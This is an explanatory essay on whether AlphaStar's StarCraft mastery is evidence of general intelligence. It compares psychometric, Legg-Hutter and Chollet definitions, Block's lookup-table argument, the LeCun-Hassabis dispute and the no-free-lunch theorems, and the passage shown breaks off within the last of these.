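# Whether mastery of games such as StarCraft is evidence of general intelligence

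## StarCraft, games and the meanings of general intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tested their programs on games since the 1950s. They used chess early on and Go later, then turned in the 2010s to StarCraft, a science-fiction war game played online and, at the top level, professionally. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

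Hardly anyone disputes that AlphaStar plays StarCraft well, but people disagree about whether its skill is evidence of general intelligence. Human players plan ahead, guess at what a rival is hiding and run an economy while under attack, so a machine that beats them seems to many people to have some of the same general ability. Others reply that the machine has learned only one game, and that enough practice will produce skill at any game, with or without intelligence. Part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean. "General intelligence" has at least three meanings in the literature, and people who call a win a sign of it may be talking about the program, the method that produced it or the whole field.

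### How StarCraft works

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without taking turns. Usually, two players start at different points on a map, each with a few worker units. Each plays one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have their own units and buildings. In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) divide winning into four steps: accumulate minerals and gas, construct buildings that produce units, amass an army, and destroy all the opponent's buildings.

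StarCraft is difficult partly because players must choose between growing their economy and building an army. Minerals spent on workers bring in more minerals later but leave fewer for soldiers now. A player who buys too many workers loses to an early attack, but buying too few means facing a bigger army ten minutes later. The right balance depends on the opponent's plans, which players can't see directly. A "fog of war" covers any part of the map where a player has no units, so players must send scouts to find out what the other side is building. No plan is best against all others, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the first announcement of the program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason.

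The game runs in real time. Players measure their pace in actions per minute (APM), and Vinyals and colleagues put the usual human range at 30 to 300, with professionals often spiking above 500. Some actions manage the economy ("macro"), and others steer individual units in a fight ("micro"). A game lasts anywhere from a few minutes to an hour. An early choice of building may decide a battle much later, and a program that learns only from the final result has to work out which of several thousand actions won or lost the game.

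The number of possible actions is also very large, because an order has several parts (what to do, which units should do it, and where) and the numbers of options for each part multiply. A player with 86 units can select a group of them in 2^86 ways, which is close to 10^26, before deciding what the group should do. DeepMind counted an average of about 10^26 legal actions at each step in the format AlphaStar used to issue orders. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on machine learning and games, gives about 35 moves for a typical chess position and about 250 for Go.

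These figures depend heavily on how one counts. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues, who modelled a person's pointing and clicking, counted roughly 10^8 possible actions, while Plaat cites estimates between 10^50 and 10^200. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much thought the game requires, but it does explain why programmers could not simply reuse the technique they had used in chess of searching ahead through possible moves and replies.

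### Why researchers use games

StarCraft attracted researchers partly for these difficulties. Plaat judges its decisions to be closer to real-world ones than those in other games used in AI research. It also has the practical advantages of any computer game, which Vinyals and colleagues listed in 2017. Each game has a clear result. Other people designed the game to be hard for humans, so researchers cannot quietly adjust the problem to suit their program. The same software runs anywhere, so research groups can compare scores, and they can also test their programs against skilled human players. Simulated games can also be run many times, far faster than people could play them. DeepMind reported that each AlphaStar agent went through up to 200 years of play in 14 days of training.

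In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that biologists breed because its generations are short. Biologists study the fly to learn about living things in general, and AI researchers hoped to learn about intelligence in general from chess. But flies share much of their biology with other animals because they have common ancestors, and no similar connection guarantees that a program's way of winning at chess has much in common with what other tasks require.

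According to Plaat, when we see a device do something that would require a human to be incredibly smart, we assume it will do well in other domains because a human would. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* why this inference is reasonable for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it through some broader ability that would be useful for other things too. A program may have acquired the same skill in another way, in which case the inference is not justified. How serious this problem is depends on what one means by general intelligence.

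### What "general intelligence" means

Psychologists gave the phrase "general intelligence" a technical sense long before computers existed. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look different. When many people take a set of such tests, scores on every pair of tests correlate positively. A statistical procedure can find the g factor, which is the single weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people.

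The correlations don't need to be large for this to work. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 1/3, the best single total accounts for (1 + 9 × 1/3)/10, or 40%, of the variation in scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) gives about 40% as the typical figure in real data, and cites a re-analysis of more than 400 studies that found such a factor every time. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports 38.9% for 76,783 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, on four tests that included reaction time and memory for numbers. The cause of the correlations is still unknown.

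Psychologists also separate fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which draws on what a person has already learned. Deary and colleagues note that crystallised abilities such as vocabulary and general knowledge hold up fairly well into old age, whereas fluid abilities such as abstract reasoning decline from young or middle adulthood. An experienced StarCraft player presumably uses both kinds of intelligence, but their rating does not show how much of each.

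The g factor describes how people differ. Calculating it requires a population and several tests, so a lone program with a StarCraft rating has no g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued over general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on g, where the term refers to correlations between abilities, not just their number. Krakauer applies the idea to machines by treating AI models as the people and standard AI tests as the test battery.

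Most AI researchers take general intelligence to mean breadth, and they use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that can do or learn the range of mental tasks that people can. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Definitions differ more in wording than in meaning. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this remark to criticise it. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard as the ability to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divide it into ten components worth 10% each.

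On a scale like this, superb play at one game adds very little to a system's score. AlphaStar would score zero for general knowledge and for reading and writing, however high its StarCraft rating. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar profile of ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They assess only what a system can accomplish and take no position on how it does it.

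Chollet rejects that neutrality, arguing that a developer can "buy" skill at any known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, however long the list of known tasks. Chollet therefore identifies intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency: how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at a new task, over some range of tasks. Suppose two players start with similar knowledge and reach identical StarCraft ratings, one after a few years and the other after two centuries. By this measure, the first is far more intelligent. Chollet refers to StarCraft specifically, holding that beating humans at it with unlimited data or unlimited engineering cannot demonstrate the stronger forms of generalisation, meaning the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. The easy repetition that makes games attractive to researchers therefore also makes a win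 at them weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

A program can be generally intelligent in one of these senses but not in another. A program that had mastered a thousand games, with centuries of practice at each, would have breadth, at least within games, but very little efficiency. One that picked up any new strategy game in an afternoon but could not read a sentence would be efficient over a narrow range. Neither example would show whether programs that are good at StarCraft also tend to be good at arithmetic, which is what a psychologist looking for g would want to know.

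### What a win might show

Even once the meaning of general intelligence is fixed, a win could be taken as evidence for different claims. The strongest is the system claim, that the particular program that won is generally intelligent. Someone who watches AlphaStar beat a professional and concludes that it could also run a company is making this claim. DeepMind did not go that far in announcing AlphaStar, and the facts it published count against the idea. The January 2019 version played only one race, against opponents playing the same race, on one map. By October the project covered all three races, but it used a separate neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts) for each, so no single network could play every side of StarCraft, let alone do anything else.

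When the player is a language model, the kind of text-predicting network behind today's chatbots, it is harder even to say which system the claim is about. A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues concede that the intelligence credited to the model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still prefer to assess the model and harness together, because developers often do not disclose how the combined system works and its parts may be hard to separate.

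A more modest claim, the method claim, is that the method behind the win would also work on many other tasks. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward such as winning, and through a form of self-play, in which a system practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. These techniques are not specific to StarCraft, and DeepMind made the method claim more than once. In January it suggested that they might help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding. In October, in its second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), it called the results "strong evidence that general-purpose learning techniques can scale". Vinyals and colleagues pointed in their research paper to personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics, which also require quick decisions based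 on partial information.

The win supports this up to a point. The same training method produced strong players of three quite different races, so it was not tied to a single set of units. But all three races belong to one game, which has a perfect simulator and a large archive of human matches. DeepMind wrote that without some prior knowledge, the system would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies. Engineers who build self-driving cars also have human recordings to imitate, but they cannot let a car spend two centuries learning from crashes on real roads.

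Informed people disagreed most openly about the progress claim, that the win shows the field to be nearer to AGI. DeepMind described AlphaStar, together with other recent projects, as "a step forward in our mission" to create intelligent systems. AlphaStar was certainly an advance on 2017, when the learning programs that Vinyals and colleagues tried on the full game made no significant headway. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AlphaStar advanced reinforcement learning ("RL") but does not count it as progress toward AGI. Its author, who used to watch a lot of StarCraft, thought it new and worth celebrating that RL could cope with so many possibilities. But the author saw no causal reasoning in AlphaStar's games, of the kind a player does by thinking "if I did this, they could do that, so I had better do something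 else". On this account, AlphaStar arrived at sensible counter-moves only because agents without them lost and dropped out of the training. The author regarded causal reasoning as the biggest known gap on the way to AGI, so a win without it left most of the work still to be done.

In the discussion below the *AlphaStar* post, one reader objected that the real world contains even more possibilities than StarCraft does, so learning to cope with them is itself progress toward AGI. That seems right, but a necessary step may be a small part of what AGI requires. Another participant doubted that causal reasoning was a separate obstacle. It looked to this participant like one more type of computation, which training could eventually find, and AlphaStar's network was still small. More games would not have settled the disagreement, because someone who holds this view will read the same win as a sign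 of what larger networks can do with much the same methods, while someone who thinks a new idea is missing will see a very good StarCraft player.

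## When winning a game counts as evidence

A result is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. The odds of the claim after seeing the result are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before a match someone gives odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) that a new program is general rather than built only for that game. The program wins. If a specialised program would have won just as often as a general one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, so the win is not evidence of generality, however brilliant the play. Suppose instead that the program does something a general system would do 80% of the time and a specialised one only 4% of the time. The likelihood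 ratio is then 20, the odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises to 20/29, or about 69%.

The difficulty of the game does not appear in this calculation. Difficulty strengthens the evidence for generality only if the game is harder for specialised programs than for general ones, and it can be easier for them. Most people would lose to a StarCraft professional in minutes, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A general system that was new to the game might lose too, while a program trained only on StarCraft would win. In that case, a decisive win is slight evidence against generality. If a general system were half as likely to win as a specialised one, a win would lower the 10% to about 5%.

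Winning the same game repeatedly does not add much evidence either, because the wins are not independent. Whatever let a specialist win the first game will let it win the others. The second result has to be something a specialist would probably fail at, such as winning a different game without further training. Two independent results with likelihood ratios of 20 each would have a combined ratio of 400, which would raise the probability of general intelligence to about 98%.

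The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. For the system claim, the rival explanation of a win is that the program can only play that game. For the method claim, it is that the training works only with a perfect simulator to practise in. For the progress claim, it is that the developers put more money and computing power into ideas that won't lead to further advances. Someone can therefore consistently treat AlphaStar's rating as almost no evidence for the system claim but fairly good evidence for the method claim.

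In each case, the second number, the probability of the win if the claim is false, is harder to estimate. It depends on what else could produce such good play.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that responds sensibly to everything but has no intelligence at all. Block was criticizing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. "Intelligence" here means having any thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

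A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through all the strings and keep the ones that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. The replies are as good as the programmers could make them, but the machine only searches a list. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

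Block also has an example from chess. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, as Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones's moves are superb, but once we learn that he found this method in a comic book, they are no evidence that he is intelligent, because anyone who knew the trick would have played just as well. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the conversation machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That dispute is about what intelligence consists in. The chess example is more useful for weighing evidence, because it shows that finding out how a player produces its moves can change what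 those moves are evidence of.

A machine can play small games from a table. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, positions. A booklet could list a good reply to every one. Larger tables soon become impossible. Block considers this objection, starting from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense (a figure Block calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 conversations to sort through, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

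Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because the argument attacks a view about the concept of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a view. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants this and then asks what a judge in the real world may conclude. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which one side keeps asking questions the other could not have prepared for, until the chance of a successful bluff is negligible. Shieber argues that a Turing test works the same way. Given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a machine that passes cannot have relied on memorised answers alone. Shieber estimates that even a table of answers that filled the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation.

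The same holds for StarCraft. Even at the low estimate of 10^8 possible actions per step, there are 10^88 possible sequences of eleven actions, while the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. Many of these sequences differ only in minor details, but a pure lookup table cannot treat similar situations alike. Good play against opponents who can act freely therefore rules out pure lookup in practice. Nobody could build the table, so its probability is practically zero and it drops out of the likelihood calculation.

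Shieber says that this argument defeats Block's objection without showing that the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. A program can be more than a lookup table and still fall far short of a general mind. Block suggests one such program, a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". A game program could likewise win by combining some memory, some search and some rules of thumb, and still be useless for anything else.

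### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take the opposite view of Block's machine. They do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided that it succeeds in a huge range of situations. They start from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

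Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
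- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, when written for some fixed general-purpose computer known as the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ_μ means that one adds up the weighted scores over every environment that a computer could simulate. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

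There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which nearly everyone continues with 10. But the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because it comes from a simpler rule, and an agent that reasons this way will tend to do well on a measure that gives simple environments the most weight. The unequal weights also mean that the "no free lunch" theorems don't apply to the measure, since they concern an even average over all possible problems.

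One game adds very little to the sum. Suppose the shortest program for the whole of StarCraft took only 1,000 bits, about the space of 125 typed characters. The game's weight would then be 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and perfect play could not add more than that. An environment with a 10-bit program can add up to 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter apply this measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V is very high for chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue's V is low everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which action has paid off after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. That learner would play chess very badly, but it learns simple regularities in many environments where Deep Blue would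 learn nothing.

Because of its tiny weight in the formula, StarCraft skill directly contributes almost nothing to universal intelligence. A win could still be a strong sign of a high total if hardly any agent could play so well without also doing well in thousands of simpler environments. Deep Blue shows that this condition did not hold for chess, and the formula does not determine whether it holds for StarCraft.

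Nobody can calculate Υ, because K is not computable. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this but distinguish a definition from a test, using randomness as a comparison. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, so Legg and Hutter think it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. They suggest estimating Υ by generating environments at random and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness attempted such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that longer calculations approach the true value, but nobody can ever be certain of having reached it.

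The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program that is short on one computer may be long on another. If a 100-bit translation program lets the second computer run everything written for the first, switching to the second raises any environment's complexity by at most 100 bits. Mathematicians usually ignore a fixed difference of this kind, but in this formula 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, which can change which of two agents scores higher. If the reference machine were designed to give StarCraft a very short code, a StarCraft specialist would get a high score.

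Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hutter was much more pessimistic by 2015, when he and Leike proved several negative results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also showed that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on the measure, misbehave drastically. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes to remove the choice by taking the physical universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest device that could compute it. Even if this works in principle, it offers no practical way to compare the weight of StarCraft with that of chess.

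Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, point out that a universal weighting gives most of its weight to games no human would ever build or enjoy. They would prefer to weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If a simple learning algorithm beat people on this measure, most readers would probably conclude that the measure doesn't match what they mean by general intelligence.

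### Chollet and the price of skill

Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible environments and defines intelligence relative to a chosen scope of tasks, in practice the tasks that humans can learn. The larger difference is that Legg and Hutter add up how well an agent performs across environments, whereas Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency depends on how much information the agent needed to reach its level of skill.

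To show that training data can produce skill, Chollet describes a device that resembles Block's table but doesn't need an exact match. It stores past situations with a suitable action for each, and when a new one comes up, it finds the closest match and takes the action stored there. Chollet says that such a device, with only a trace of ability to generalise, could "solve" any task for which unlimited training data is available, including any video game. This is hard to dispute in principle, but it may not hold for StarCraft in practice. The stored situations have to be packed closely enough for the nearest one to be a good guide, and the number of possible situations, which makes an exact table impossible, makes this difficult too. If a modest store were enough, it would be because the device was very good at judging which situations are alike, and that is already part of understanding the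 game.

The formal definition distinguishes a skill program, which plays the game, from an intelligent system, which produces skill programs. On this account, a procedure for training neural networks on games is an intelligent system, and the finished network is one of its skill programs, no more intelligent than the paper on which a proof is written. AlphaStar's playing network therefore can't be intelligent by this definition, and the question is about the procedure that trained it. This moves the argument from the system claim towards the method claim.

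Chollet then measures three quantities for each task, using the same idea of complexity as Legg and Hutter. H(S) is the length of the shortest program S that plays well enough in the final evaluation, and H(S | X) is the number of additional bits needed to specify S when X is already available.

- Priors are the part of the solution that the system has at the start: P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
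- Experience is the useful information that arrives in training. At each step one takes the number of bits by which the new data could shorten the remaining description of S, given what the system has learned so far. E is the sum of these over all steps, divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the starting system nor the training situations supply: GD = H(S | T, initial system) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

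A system's score on one task is roughly its skill multiplied by GD / (P + E). Its intelligence is the average of these scores over all the tasks in the scope, weighted by how much people value each task.

In another example with invented numbers, a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Two systems both start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2, and both have a GD of 0.3. The first learns quickly and reaches the required skill with an E of 0.4, so it scores 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The second has to see the same facts many times before it learns them. The facts count as new information each time, so its E climbs to 1.4 and it scores 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19. Both systems end up playing equally well, but the first scores more than twice as high.

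The top of the fraction matters just as much for games. If the simplest program that does perfectly in training is also good enough in the evaluation, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system plays. Chollet gives a small example of a task where GD is above zero. A learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a preference for simple explanations, but Chollet's example shows that the simplest summary of the past may leave out information that matters later.

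A program that has practised for the equivalent of centuries in a perfect simulator of the game it will be tested on may therefore score low, with a large E in the denominator and a small GD in the numerator. Nobody knows how small GD is for StarCraft, since human opponents can still do things that never came up in training. GD can't be calculated either, because H is the same uncomputable quantity as K. H also depends on the reference machine in the same way, so Chollet's formula has both technical problems that Υ has. The formula also requires someone to decide which tasks belong to the scope and how much weight each gets. Chollet acknowledges that these choices are subjective. In practice, he recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and measuring how much practice each needs to reach the same level.

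Another objection is that efficiency is only one of the things people value in intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, the speaker who answers the questions agrees that quick learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficiency. Legg and Hutter had already chosen to leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their definition does favor learning from little data, since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward. People also often care about what someone can do now, regardless of what it took to get there. A hospital, for example, would want the better surgeon even if the other candidate had trained for half as long.

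Chollet does not claim to have found the "one true" definition of intelligence, and he lists other kinds of efficiency that might matter, in computation, time, energy and risk. But even someone who cares only about breadth of ability has a reason to ask how a program became good at StarCraft. If it needed little practice, it can probably learn other things for which practice is scarce, whereas if it needed an enormous amount, its skill is little evidence of how it would do at tasks that have no simulator.

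### What theory leaves open

None of these theories specifies how probable a given win would be without generality. Block's argument shows that the probability is never zero as a matter of logic, and Shieber's shows that pure memorisation adds practically nothing to it. In Chollet's view, the probability is close to 1 for any game that a machine can practise without limit, which would make the likelihood ratio for such a win about 1 as well. Someone who thinks that StarCraft is too varied to master by brute practice will put the probability much lower, though both they and Chollet can accept every formula above.

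The probability of a win without generality also changes with time and money. A specialised program that no one could have built in 1990 may be a routine project thirty years later, so a win that would once have been strong evidence of generality can become weak evidence even though the game is the same. The probability also depends on how the developers chose the test. A win without generality is far more likely if they picked the game first and then worked for years until some program won than if a stranger picked the game on the morning of the test. Estimating the probability requires looking at what specialised programs have managed to do, and at what happens to the winners when somebody changes the rules.

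## The argument that there is no general intelligence

If general intelligence does not exist, no program has it, and no victory at StarCraft or any other game can be evidence that one does. Several prominent researchers hold that it does not exist, for different reasons. Some point out that people can do only a few of all possible tasks. Others cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns what any method of search or learning can achieve. Many psychologists accept that scores on mental tests correlate but doubt that a single ability causes the correlations.

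### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued against the idea of general intelligence in a December 2025 podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*. The Decoder quotes him in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He said humans "suck" at chess, for example, because we don't have enough memory to work through the tree of possible moves and replies level by level.

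LeCun has also imagined a device that, from infancy, scrambles the signals from a person's eyes, always in the same way, so that points close together in the world arrive far apart in the brain. No information would be lost, but the person would never see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. Evolution has fitted the brain to a world in which nearby points usually belong to the same object.

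Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is success across all computable environments. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He considered a system general if its architecture is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. As for chess, he was more impressed that humans had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

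The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker half of this reply. A laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. A general learner has to find the right program from experience in a reasonable time, which is much harder than running a program someone else has supplied.

The point about inventing chess is better. Natural selection can't have prepared anyone specifically for chess or aircraft design, so whatever lets people do these things carries over to tasks far from the ones that shaped it. Even the scrambled eyes are an example of this. A person born with them would see badly, but an engineer could record the signals, notice which ones tend to change together, and use that to put them back in order.

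Hassabis doesn't always use the term in the same way, either. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. This definition refers to human abilities, whereas the claim about Turing machines does not. LeCun's complaint that people say "general" when they mean "human-level" applies fairly well to this definition.

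### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun developed the argument in February 2026 with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as plan, walk and think abstractly. The other is that humanity can produce specialists in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reject both as circular because people define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it.

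LeCun and his co-authors use Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, as their main example. With a modern computer, a programmer can fairly easily write a program that plays far better than Carlsen. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only relative to other humans. They think we overlook this because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

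This is true, but "good at" nearly always involves a comparison. A cheetah is slow compared with a jet, but it is still a fast animal. The Carlsen example is more relevant to what a machine's victory means. If the best human chess is poor compared with what a computer can easily do, beating the best human is not a demanding test for a computer. The same may be true of parts of StarCraft, such as issuing hundreds of accurate orders a minute.

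LeCun and his co-authors also answer Hassabis. They say that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A small calculation supports them. Sixty on-or-off signals can form 2^60 patterns, or about 10^18. A rule that answers yes or no to each pattern, with no regularity to exploit, takes about 10^18 bits to store, which is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. Nobody could learn such a rule, and nearly all possible rules are of this kind. But these rules are just long lists of arbitrary answers. It is hard to think of a reason to learn one, and no finite machine could do so either.

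Their other argument is that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so specialists will beat it. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, unless it had specialised parts inside it. This assumes that a system must spend energy separately on learning each task. If two tasks have something in common, learning the first reduces the energy needed to learn the second. They accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Only experiments can show which effect is larger. Even if specialists were always better at their own tasks, a system could still be good at a great many.

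The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. SAI is measured by how fast the system learns new tasks. LeCun and his co-authors consider this close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and see no reason to benchmark progress against humans. They do not define what makes a task useful.

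A system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would be generally intelligent in the usual sense of breadth, whatever its designers called it. LeCun himself describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which would help with almost any task. His dispute with Hassabis is therefore largely about whether to call a wide but limited range of abilities "general".

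Games could still be evidence of SAI if a system learned them quickly, but the proposed measure doesn't specify whether "quickly" refers to elapsed time or the amount of play. AlphaStar's agents learned in far less time than any professional, but they needed far more play. Chollet's measure would count the amount of play, not the elapsed time.

### Kelly and the single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case almost nine years earlier. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) objects to treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. The version on his own site, The Technium, concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that humans do not have general-purpose minds, "and neither will AIs".

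Even if intelligence has several dimensions, some comparisons still make sense. Bodies differ in height, weight and shape, but an elephant is still bigger than a mouse. A machine that surpassed people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than they are under any weighting of the dimensions. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to Kelly, calls such arguments unconvincing and says that machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually. Another reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human cognition need not limit machines.

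Kelly's argument is stronger when applied to single results. If intelligence has many dimensions, a StarCraft rating measures a few of them at most, and the program's ability on the others remains unknown.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics of general intelligence rely on a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of places to search, each of which holds one of a finite set of values. A "problem" f assigns a value to every place. An algorithm chooses where to look next on the basis of what it has already seen, and never looks in the same place twice. For any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, they prove that

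Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is the list of values the algorithm has found after m looks, P is the probability of getting that list, and Σ_f adds up this probability over all possible problems. The totals are the same for both algorithms, so their average scores are also the same, however one scores a list. On average, a method that always moves towards higher values is no better at finding the highest one than a method that always moves towards lower values, or one that looks at random.

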